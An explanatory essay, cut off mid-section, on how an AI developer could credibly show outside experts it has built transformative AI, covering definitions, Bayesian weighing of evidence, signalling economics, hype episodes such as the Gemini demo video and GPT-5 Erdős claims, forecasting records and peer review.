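# How an AI developer could show outside experts that it has built a transformative AI

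## What the developer claims, and whom it must convince

Transformative AI is AI that changes society on a scale comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Researchers and funders have used the term since 2016, mostly for something still to come. Recently, AI companies have begun to make claims that suggest it is getting closer. In November 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a conference in Abu Dhabi that AI had not been as smart as the best scientists in most cases at the start of the year, but that in most cases it now is smarter. Dir.bg's *Sam Altman Claims That Artificial Intelligence Is Already Smarter Than the Best Scientists* notes that he offered no concrete evidence.

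A developer that really had built a transformative AI would have to do better than that. Most of the people it needed to persuade could not look inside the system and would already have heard many inflated claims. Which evidence should persuade them depends on exactly what the developer is claiming, and it is making several claims at once.

### What counts as transformative

The definition comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, and led it for many years before he left in 2024. He wanted a term for the kind of AI that would matter most to a funder, whatever one thinks about machine consciousness. Since the comparison with the industrial revolution leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed version, under which an AI counts if it fits at least one of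 three descriptions:

- It can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages worldwide.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for instance as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

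Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, wrote that readers kept underestimating how large a change he meant. He blamed popular talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the shift that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than anything the Black Death or the two world wars produced.

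Ajeya Cotra, who forecast the arrival of transformative AI for Open Philanthropy, defines it as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five (Filan, 2021, *Forecasting Transformative AI*). The factor of ten comes from the industrial revolution, when growth rose from roughly 0.1% a year to roughly 1%, according to figures she gave in the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*.

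Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is different from transformative AI, though people often use the terms interchangeably. AGI means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, while transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. Karnofsky gives the example of a system that could be transformative without being AGI. It reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments, and speeds up technology enormously, but lacks many ordinary human abilities. Conversely, a machine that could do any office job, but at a thousand times the wage, would be general and would change very little. Cotra tries to avoid the term AGI. In January 2026 she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that it "practically begs to be watered down", and OpenAI has since declared an AGI era, to judge by Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

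A record score on a test is even further away. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from its weights, a huge set of numbers adjusted during training. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. During a test, the model usually runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The score therefore measures the model and harness together, and a better harness can raise it without any change to the model.

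Even a very good benchmark answers only a small part of the question of whether an AI is transformative. Hundreds of experts worked on OpenAI's GDPval, which consists of realistic tasks from real occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) praises the care that went into it but calls the approach of predicting job automation from benchmarks "fundamentally flawed". Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a familiar cycle in which someone proposes a test that only an intelligent being could pass, a machine passes it, and onlookers conclude that the test never required intelligence. Developers find this maddening, but the onlookers are often right that the test covered less than everyone had supposed.

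### A claim made in advance

Because a transformative AI is defined by its effects, a developer that announces one before releasing it is partly making a forecast. At the time of the announcement, the world economy is growing as it was before, and nobody can point to a transformation because none has happened.

Cotra gets around this by asking what a system could cause. Her forecast is about a single model that would bring about the transition if many copies of it were at work everywhere. Such a claim can be true before the model is deployed, just as a bridge can be strong enough to carry forty tonnes before the first lorry crosses it. But the model can't be tested the way an engineer tests a bridge by loading it, because nobody can deploy it across the whole economy as a trial. Cotra concedes that a definition based on impact is not concrete, and says that she and her colleagues had more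 specific pictures in mind when they thought about strategy.

Two of Karnofsky's three descriptions depend on a judgment that only later generations can make, because it takes hindsight to name the main driver of a historical transition. Someone could check the other description, which is in terms of jobs and wages, beforehand, at least on a sample of tasks. His later writing also moves toward something testable. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, in Cold Takes, concentrates on systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

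An early claim can still be correct. Muehlhauser observes that the impact of the industrial revolution may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, though most of it had yet to happen. Someone who said so in 1810 could have been right but would have had very little evidence to show others.

The record of AI forecasting should make both the developer and the experts modest. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's 2020 report with foreseeing much about the AI boom, but judges that its central estimate for transformative AI, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. In early 2026 Cotra published predictions for the year, and with ten months left she found that those for software engineering were much too conservative, as she admits in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Since both forecasts erred by being too cautious, the fact that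 part of the developer's claim is only a forecast is a weak reason to dismiss it.

### Four links

Developers' terms often need to be made more precise before anyone can test claims that use them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, predicted what it calls "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research had to make several inferences to specify what would make that prediction true. A claim to have built a transformative AI usually starts from some achievement and contains four statements, each of which can be false even when all the earlier ones are true.

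1. Result: the system produced this thing, and the thing is what the developer says it is.
2. Authorship: the system produced it itself, without people supplying the steps that mattered.
3. Ability: the system can do such work reliably, over a broad range of problems and at a bearable cost.
4. Sufficiency: that ability is enough to transform society.

A hypothetical company says its model does nine months of drug research in a day. As proof, it presents a new molecule that blocks a protein involved in lung scarring.

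Outsiders can test most of the result without the company's help. An independent laboratory can make the molecule, measure whether it blocks the protein, and search patents and journals for anything similar. But the laboratory can't tell from these checks whether the model produced the molecule or a chemist already had it.

Even if the molecule did come out of the model, the company's chemists may have chosen the protein, supplied two years of unpublished measurements and discarded four hundred useless candidates before they reached the good one. That wouldn't make the molecule any worse, but it would make the claim about authorship false. To judge authorship, an outsider needs the molecule's provenance, meaning the record of which system ran, how much people helped, how many attempts it took and what they cost.

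Even a genuine success doesn't establish the model's ability if it is the only one. If the company tried two hundred proteins and each run used $2 million of computing, the molecule cost $400 million, and a team of chemists might well have been cheaper. The model may also do well only on proteins that people have studied for decades. To find out, someone outside the company needs to pick the next fifty proteins and see every outcome, including the failures.

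Even if all of that is true, a drug that normally takes ten years to reach patients would still take about nine years and three months if the model cut nine months of the work to a day. Copies of the model could work on thousands of diseases at once, which would matter far more than the months saved on any one of them, but clinical trials, factories and regulators would then limit how quickly the drugs reached patients. The company might reply that a model this good at chemistry will soon do the same for materials, or for AI research itself. That would bring the case much closer to Karnofsky's description of the AI scientist, but it is a new claim about the model's ability, and the molecule is weak evidence for it.

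People often jump from the first link to the last. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in collaboration with Claude. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, responded that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, asked why, in that case, there was still no fully self-driving car, when most 17-year-olds learn to drive in twenty hours of practice, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). LeCun's objection concerns breadth, which is part of ability, and it could stand even if the proof is sound. Neither man was arguing about authorship, although the word "collaboration" leaves open how much of the proof was Claude's work.

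### Who has to be convinced

Scientists in the relevant field care first about the result. They need the result itself, a way to check it, and an explanation they can follow. In September 2026 mathematicians were still trying to understand OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, because they found the proof nearly incomprehensible (Landymore, 2026, *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One of the Toughest Math Problems*). OpenAI then published hundreds more mathematical papers, and prominent mathematicians complained, according to Dir.bg, that the company had turned their community into an unpaid checking team. A developer that wants to convince experts needs their time, which is limited.

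The experts also have something at stake. In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each said that one of its models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly computers can solve certain hard problems. Digital Journal summarized scientists' reactions in its headline, *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Someone who has built years of work on a conjecture isn't a neutral judge of its refutation, but probably has the strongest motive of anyone to find any mistake in it.

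An evaluator is a person or organisation that tests AI systems, mainly to measure their abilities. One spectacular output is of little use for this. Evaluators need access to the model, knowledge of the harness, tasks that the developer has never seen, and enough runs to count the failures. METR, the evaluator where Cotra now works, rates a task's difficulty by how long it would take a human expert, and so can report the length of task that a model completes half the time. Even this figure depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts it around twenty times higher for software tasks whose results are easy to verify than for METR's own set. The author had expected it to be about four times higher. A developer could truthfully publish the larger number and still give readers quite a wrong idea of how broad the model's abilities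 are.

Governments must act before the effects arrive for their action to be useful, so sufficiency matters more to them than to a chemist. They also need to know what the developer has done. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists what an outside party might want to confirm, including the properties of a training run, the results of evaluations and the amount of computing power. Governments currently get much of this information from developers, for example through system cards, which are published reports on a model's capabilities, tests and risks. The board holds that self-reporting doesn't replace external verification. It adds that current techniques for reading a model's inner workings are too weak to prove much to another party, so officials can't check a developer's claims simply by having someone inspect the model.

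Rival developers will want to know about a developer's intentions as well as its system's abilities. The policy researcher Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that competitors want to know that a company is taking precautions, because that would let them take precautions too. He was writing about claims that a system is safe. A claim that a system is powerful may have the opposite effect, because a rival who believes it and has seen no sign of restraint has a strong reason to hurry. A developer that hopes to slow a race therefore has to prove to its competitors both that its system is powerful and that it is acting with restraint.

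The public can't check any of the links directly and mostly has to rely on other people's conclusions, but it can still ask sensible questions. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* suggests asking what the company measured, who evaluated the system, and whether the results hold up outside the conditions the company chose for its demonstration.

### Why a developer might speak, or keep quiet

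A developer's most practical reason to convince others that its AI is transformative is security. Anyone who copies the model's weights has the model, so a company facing a foreign intelligence service would want its government's help. Officials are unlikely to provide that help on a large scale if they think the model is ordinary. A developer might also want hospitals, employers and legislators to have time to prepare. It might want to go more slowly itself and need competitors to agree, and Brundage expects more corner-cutting on safety as long as nobody can credibly show good conduct. It might also want money from investors, who pay for the prospect of a transformative AI, and this incentive is one reason other people discount the announcement.

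A developer may have good reasons to stay silent. The hypothetical drug company could patent its molecules and grow rich without revealing its AI. If it announces the AI, rivals learn that such a system is possible, which may be the most valuable hint they could get, and thieves learn where to look. Proving the claim is riskier than announcing it. As Brundage points out, the information that would convince outsiders may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property, and a company that shares it alone takes a commercial risk that its competitors avoid. Even basic facts, such as a facility's location or computing capacity, can reveal strategically sensitive information, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The developer also risks ridicule. Critics made fun of OpenAI when it presented GPT-5 in 2025 as having doctoral-level intelligence, according to Dir.bg.

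As a compromise, the developer could show the evidence to a few reviewers under a non-disclosure agreement. The developer would keep its secrets, and the reviewers could form an informed opinion. Everyone else would then have to decide how far to trust the reviewers, who may not be free to explain what changed their minds.

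## What makes a claim believable, and why many are taken for hype

Outsiders who can't inspect a system have to judge the developer's claim from what the company tells and shows them. They can weigh each piece of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is worthless because it is equally likely either way. The further the ratio rises above 1, the more the evidence should raise their confidence.

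### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that before any announcement an expert thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that a certain company has built a transformative AI. A company that had one would announce it with probability 0.9. A company that didn't would make the same announcement with probability 0.3, perhaps because it needs investors or because its staff have fooled themselves.

Suppose 100 of 5,000 companies have built a transformative AI, and 90 of those announce it. Of the 4,900 that haven't built one, 1,470 announce that they have. Only 90 of the 1,560 announcements are true, so an expert who hears one should give it about a 6% chance of being true.

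Now suppose every company that made the announcement takes a test run by outsiders. A company with the AI has an 80% chance of passing, and one without it has a 2% chance. On average, 72 companies with the AI and about 29 without it pass, so there is about a 71% chance that a company that passes has the AI.

Calculating with odds gives the same answer faster. The expert starts at odds of 1 to 49. The announcement has a likelihood ratio of 3 (0.9 divided by 0.3), which raises the odds to 3 to 49. The test has a likelihood ratio of 40, which raises them to 120 to 49.

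The test is powerful mostly because few companies without the AI would pass it. If such companies passed with probability 0.2 instead of 0.02, the ratio would fall to 4 and the expert would end up about 20% confident in the claim. A developer planning a demonstration should therefore focus more on ruling out other ways of getting the same result than on showing its system at its best.

An expert's starting probability matters too. An expert who began at 1 in 1,000 would reach only 11% after the same announcement and test, and neither expert would have made a mistake. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Erdosgate*, invokes the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Here, that means a claim that starts with a low probability needs evidence with a high likelihood ratio.

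### When two results are really one

The expert could multiply the two ratios because the example assumed that a company's readiness to make a false announcement had no bearing on its chance of passing the test without the AI. Often the two are connected. Suppose a second group of outsiders runs another test with the same pass rates. Multiplying by 40 again would raise the expert's belief from 71% to 99%. But suppose both groups drew their questions from one pool, which had leaked into the training data of any company that passed the first test without having the AI. Such a company would nearly always pass the second test too. If its probability of passing is 0.9 and a genuine company's is 0.95, the second pass raises the expert's belief only from 71% to 72%.

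Any further evidence should be judged by how probable it is given the evidence already available. An announcement, an interview with the chief executive and a table of in-house test scores all come from the same company, with the same motive. If its researchers have misread their own results, all three will contain the same mistake. Newspaper articles based on the announcement add nothing, even if there are fifty of them.

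A company can also weaken good evidence by choosing which results to show. Suppose it runs its system on thirty unrelated tests, each of which an ordinary system has a 2% chance of passing by luck. An ordinary system would then have a 45% chance of passing at least one. If the company publishes only a single pass, the likelihood ratio is at most about 2.2, and the expert who gave the claim a 6% chance of being true should raise that to about 12%.

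### Cheap talk

A company that hasn't built a transformative AI might announce one anyway, because an announcement takes almost no money or effort, and takes the same amount whether or not the claim is true. Economists call such a statement cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker has a known reason to exaggerate.

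Their standard example applies easily to AI. The developer knows how capable its system is on a scale from 0 to 1, while the listener considers every value equally likely. The listener wants to act on the true value, but the developer wants the listener to act on a value 0.1 higher. Listeners can't take exact claims at face value, because if they did, a developer whose system was at 0.5 would claim 0.6.

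A vague statement can still be believable, though. Suppose the developer says only whether its system is below or above 0.3. Listeners act on the middle of the stated range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". A developer at exactly 0.3 would like them to act on 0.4, a bias of 0.1. Since 0.4 is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, that developer is equally happy with either statement, and developers on either side of 0.3 do best by telling the truth. With this bias, more precise messages would give some developers a reason to lie. Once the bias reaches 0.25, listeners can learn nothing from what the developer says.

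A developer's word is therefore more believable to some listeners than to others. A company raising money wants investors to value it as highly as possible whether or not its claims are true, so they have almost no reason to believe it on its word alone. A company asking a government to guard its data centres would gain little from bringing in soldiers and inspectors to protect an ordinary model, so officials can take its word more seriously, unless it also wants a subsidy.

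### Costly signals

Some acts are more convincing than statements because they wouldn't be worthwhile for someone whose claim was false. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses education as an example. Employers can't see which applicants are able, so they pay 2 to anyone with a degree and 1 to everyone else. Getting the degree takes effort equivalent to 0.75 in pay for an able person and 1.5 for a less able one. Since the degree raises pay by 1, only able people get it, and employers can use it to identify them even if it taught them nothing.

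The signal works because the cost differs between the two kinds of people, and plenty of expensive acts fail this test. A ten-billion-dollar data centre costs the same whether or not the model inside it is any good. Keeping a model off the general market, as OpenAI did for a time with GPT-2 and Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, is even less suitable as proof of ability. A company with a brilliant model gives up a lot of sales by withholding it, while a company with a poor one gives up very little, so the cost runs in the wrong direction. (Withholding may still be good evidence that a company is cautious.)

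A guarantee would make the claim more believable. Suppose a developer promises to pay a customer $1 billion if its system fails at an agreed job. The promise costs $20 million on average if the system has a 2% chance of failing, and $900 million if it has a 90% chance. Signing still shows only what the developer believes, because a company that has sincerely misjudged its own system will sign too.

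Outsiders can also make false claims riskier for developers. Brundage proposes a global scheme that would pay whistleblowers well for exposing such claims, modelled on the bounties that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays for reports of financial fraud. His proposal is aimed at false claims of safety, such as when a lab deceptively chooses which model to show its auditors. A lab could use the same trick to support a false claim of capability, and the bounty would discourage that too.

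### Proof, and the price of giving it

A developer can also offer evidence that it couldn't produce if its claim were false. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. The paper is mainly about claims that a system is safe, secure, fair or private, but the definition fits capability claims just as well. It gives the example of air passengers, who trust aircraft makers because of the laws, standards and institutions around flying, and hardly because of advertising.

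Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, asked what happens when sellers can prove their quality but can't forge the proof. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and proof is free. Buyers might start by assuming that a silent seller is average, at 0.5. Then every seller above 0.5 gains by disclosing. Buyers notice that only the lower half is still silent and value silent sellers at 0.25, so every seller above 0.25 discloses too. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing, and buyers can infer its quality from its silence. If proof were free in AI too, outsiders could assume the worst about any company that announced a transformative AI and then refused a test.

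But proof costs money. If every seller that discloses must pay a price *c*, a seller of quality *q* that does so ends up with *q* − *c*. If everyone below some threshold *t* stays silent, buyers value the silent sellers at their average, *t*/2. A seller at the threshold does equally well either way, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*. At a price of 0.2, every seller below 0.4 stays silent, and buyers value them all at 0.2. A seller at 0.39 is nearly twice as good as buyers assume, but would have only 0.19 left after paying for proof. At a price of 0.5 or more, no seller discloses.

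For an AI developer, *c* is mainly how much providing the evidence helps rivals and attackers. A full record of how a model solved a problem may help a competitor train its own model, and every tester with access is another person a thief could target.

The model assumes that every seller loses the same amount by disclosing, which is probably wrong for AI, since the best systems are most worth stealing. Suppose companies with systems below 0.9 lose nothing by disclosing, while those with systems above 0.9 lose 0.8. Then companies below about 0.35 stay silent, as do those above 0.9, and outsiders value them all at about 0.35. Someone who assumed that every silent company had a weak system would be right about more than three-quarters of them and badly wrong about the rest.

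Brundage suggests several ways to make sharing evidence less harmful to a company. If a law required every company to share certain information, none would be at a disadvantage for going first. Neutral auditors could vouch for a claim without passing on all the evidence behind it. Rivals could also exchange information a little at a time as trust grew.

### "They would say that"

The commonest reason for dismissing a developer's claim is that the developer profits from it. An article in Salon about Anthropic's announcement of a new enzyme system calls the company's publicity propaganda, meant to persuade people to hand their money and control of the technology to Silicon Valley. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

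1. The developer gains if people believe the claim.
2. Someone who gains from being believed will make the claim whether or not it is true.
3. The fact that the developer made the claim is therefore no evidence for it.
4. The developer's word is the only evidence there is.
5. So outsiders should disregard the claim.

Developers usually gain from being believed, but the gain from a false claim can be short-lived if outsiders expose it within a day.

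The second premise is too strong. Companies that have the AI have the same motive to announce it as companies that don't, and they also have the reason that it's true, which is why the worked example used 0.9 and 0.3. In one real case, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics questions that each carry a large reward.

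In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions), describes how he weighed that remark. Whether he thought Hassabis was a serious person or was exaggerating influenced his forecast more than anything else. He gave a 40% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2030. The median expert and the median superforecaster on the same panel both gave about 20%. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. If the proof is correct, Hassabis was roughly right about the date, though a rival solved the problem first. One good prediction doesn't make him reliable, but Mayland was right to treat his statement as evidence even though Hassabis had a stake in the matter.

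Even if the announcement were no evidence, the expert in the example would stay at 1 in 50. People who make this argument often conclude that the claim is false because the company's word is worth nothing, which doesn't follow. An announcement counts against a claim only if companies without the AI are more likely to make one than companies with it, which could happen if those with it mostly preferred secrecy. If a company with the AI would announce it with probability 0.2, and a company without it would claim to have it with probability 0.3, the expert should drop from 2% to about 1.3%.

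The fourth premise fails most clearly. A stake in the outcome makes someone's testimony less credible, but it doesn't affect evidence that others can check for themselves. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after his company's stock-market debut, as the Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* points out. But a mathematician at MIT could still run the computer check on his own machine, according to Eisenstadt and Metz in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*.

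Even when outsiders can check the results, the developer's self-interest still influences which ones it shows and how it describes them. In two well-known embarrassments, one at Google and one at OpenAI, the outputs were genuine but the problem was how they were described.

### The Gemini video

In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with a video. Someone talks to the model, draws, plays games and moves cups around, and the model seems to watch, listen and reply in real time. Google disclosed at the start of the video that it had shortened sequences. In the video's description, it added that it had reduced the delays and trimmed the model's answers, according to the law firm Kelley Drye.

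The model had in fact seen no video and heard no speech. Google's staff had taken still frames from the footage and typed their prompts, as the company confirmed in the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*. Google had published many of the prompts itself on the day the video came out. They appear in a post by its creative director, Chen (2023), in *How it’s Made*, and they show how much help the model had:

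- Shown a picture of a fist by itself, the model saw a person knocking on a door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors after seeing all three hand shapes together, with a hint that this was a game.
- In the cup trick, the staff told the model where the ball was and worked through two swaps as examples before asking about a third. Chen admits that swapping two empty cups sometimes fooled it.
- In the video the model seems to invent a geography game when it sees a map. The staff had actually typed out the rules and given it examples of a right and a wrong guess.

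The BBC adds that the model worked out what a toy duck was made of only after someone told it in writing that the duck squeaked.

Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, insisted that the Gemini video was "completely real" because all the prompts and responses were real (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). She was right that Gemini produced the responses, but the video misled viewers by making the model seem to invent a game that people had given it. It also misled them about the model's ability, because answering typed questions about selected stills is much easier than following a live scene. The BBC still found the model impressive and put it about level with OpenAI's GPT-4.

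A US advertising watchdog later opened an inquiry. Google agreed to unlist the video, removing it from search results, but kept it viewable beside the post explaining how the company had made it. The watchdog never ruled on whether the video was misleading, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024).

### The ten Erdős problems

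The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, tracks on a website. In October 2025 OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5 to look for solutions, and eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) reports how their description of the results changed within days.

Sébastien Bubeck first wrote that GPT-5 was "superhuman at literature search", joking that it had "solved" Erdős problem 339 by finding that someone else had solved it twenty years earlier. His colleague Mark Sellke then reported that GPT-5 had identified ten more problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on another eleven. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, later announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bubeck's post was accurate, but Weil's treated problems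 that a website listed as open as problems that nobody had solved.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he hasn't seen a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about. Weil deleted his post. Bubeck later explained that his remark about problem 339 was tongue-in-cheek and that he wanted to show how AI helps researchers navigate existing knowledge. Marcus didn't believe him, and compared the affair to OpenAI's 2019 claim that its robot had "solved" the Rubik's cube, which he also considers misleading.

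The critics had interests as well. Hassabis, who called the episode "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun of Meta, who mocked it, both worked for OpenAI's competitors, as The Decoder's account shows. Readers didn't need to trust them, or even Bloom, because anyone could look up the papers.

Some of the criticism went too far. GPT-5 found papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed, which is a real ability, though different from solving open problems. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet, but *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) shows that the search was difficult. Bloom's site began numbering the problems only in 2024, so searching for a problem's number would not turn up older papers. Problem 339 comes from a hundred-page paper that lists many other problems and has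 roughly 700 citations. Mathematicians usually have to follow long chains of references or guess the right search phrase, whereas GPT-5 could start from the statement of the problem.

In May 2026 OpenAI made another claim about an Erdős problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that certain grids were essentially the best arrangement, but an internal OpenAI model found better ones. This time, according to OpenAI, outside mathematicians checked the proof before the announcement. Nine of them, including Bloom, wrote a companion paper explaining the argument, as Computational Complexity (2026) reports. Bloom had publicly embarrassed the company seven months earlier and had no obvious reason to help it, so his support is much stronger evidence than a friend's endorsement would be. Daniel Litt, another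 of the nine, called it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

The Gemini video and the October posts are a poor basis for estimating how often developers make false claims. People remember them because they went wrong, and a list of such cases leaves out every claim that held up. But they do suggest being most suspicious of edited demonstrations and of posts by excited staff that nobody outside the company has checked.

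### Experts who expected too little

Skeptical forecasts about AI have also been wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry specialists and superforecasters. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the institute published the results. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

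A commenter on the post noted that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had solved three between them. But an older and broader study came out the same way. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares some of their answers with what happened. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%.

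Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in green energy, so they weren't simply gloomy about technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

Not everyone underestimates AI. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions that 421 people made for 2025. Most of them had worked on AI for five years or less, or not at all, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the best AI score on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. They guessed too high on one programming test and too low on a cybersecurity test. But even this group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, when the true figure was $30.4 billion.

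Late forecasts can also be weaker evidence of slow AI progress than they seem. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) collected forecasts of when an AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem on its own. The median was December 2035, but only 17 people contributed. The solution also has to be published in a peer-reviewed journal to count, so some of them may have chosen later dates to allow for publication delays.

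Most of these surprises were in test scores, so they are evidence of what AI systems can do, but much weaker evidence of whether those abilities would transform society. They should still make experts less confident in rejecting a claim when their only objection is that the ability sounds too advanced for this year.

### Dismissing every claim

In the worked example, a reader who dismisses every announcement is right 94% of the time. The reader could get that score without reading any of the announcements, so it isn't evidence of good judgment. The same reader is wrong about 72 of the 101 companies that go on to pass the outside test.

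People who habitually dismiss claims as hype also tend to miss whatever is true in an exaggerated claim. Someone who concluded in October 2025 that GPT-5 was useless for mathematics, because it hadn't solved the ten problems it was said to have solved, would have missed a tool that could save researchers weeks of searching the literature.

Old failures also become less relevant. A company's past exaggerations are evidence about how it describes its work, and may stay relevant for as long as the same people run it, but they are much weaker evidence about what its newest system can do. An expert may reasonably trust OpenAI's announcements no more than in 2025 and still think that a new one, before examining the evidence for it, is much more likely to be true than it would have been then.

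A claim that is probably false can still be worth investigating. Based on the announcement alone, the expert in the example gives the company a 6% chance of having the AI, and the outside test would detect a real one four times out of five. If the test costs $5 million, and leaving aside the cost of false alarms, a government should run it if missing a real transformative AI would cost the country more than about $110 million.

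## Peer publication and what it can establish

Scientists usually try to convince one another through peer publication. A journal editor asks referees, who are experts in the field with no part in the work, to criticise a manuscript, and accepts it only after considering their reports.

AI companies also publish a great deal without peer review, including preprints, system cards and announcements on their own websites. A preprint is a manuscript that its authors put online themselves, often in the same layout as a journal article. Any of these documents can be long, candid and correct, but the developer decides what goes into them, and nobody outside the company can delay publication until the developer answers a difficult question.

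### What referees do

At a scientific journal the process usually goes like this:

1. An editor reads the manuscript and rejects it if it seems unimportant or plainly flawed. The most selective journals turn away most submissions at this point.
2. The editor picks a few referees, who are usually unpaid and anonymous.
3. The referees ask whether the conclusions follow from the data, whether the authors compared their method with good alternatives, whether someone else got there first, and whether a reader could repeat the work.
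4. The authors run more experiments, tone down their claims or argue back.
5. The referees read the new version and the editor decides, sometimes after several rounds. Some journals then publish the referees' reports along with the paper.

Referees normally read the authors' account of the system without running it, and assume the data are as described. A referee can notice that an experiment lacks a control group, but can't detect four hundred failed attempts that the authors never mentioned. Some computer-science conferences have committees that try out the authors' code, but this is possible only if the authors hand it over and the committee has enough computing power to run it.

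Referees also miss errors in the papers they review. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. Those who replied noticed two on average. If each referee has a one-in-four chance of catching a given flaw, three referees working independently will all miss it 42% of the time.

Acceptance also depends partly on luck. In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two separate committees judge the same 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and each rejected about half of what the other accepted (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*). Much of that disagreement was probably about how interesting the papers were, but it still makes a single acceptance or rejection weak evidence.

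Of the four statements in a developer's claim, peer review helps most with the result, because referees can often tell whether it is new and whether the reported evidence supports it. They can question the authors about authorship and ability, but mostly have to believe the answers. Sufficiency is usually outside their expertise. An enzyme expert, for example, has no special insight into economic growth.

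### AlphaGo

In October 2015 DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, invited Fan Hui, the European champion of the board game Go, to play its program AlphaGo in private. AlphaGo won all five formal games. A neutral referee oversaw the match and an editor from *Nature* watched. The people in the room had excellent evidence of AlphaGo's ability, but it was no use to anyone else because the public heard nothing about the match for more than three months.

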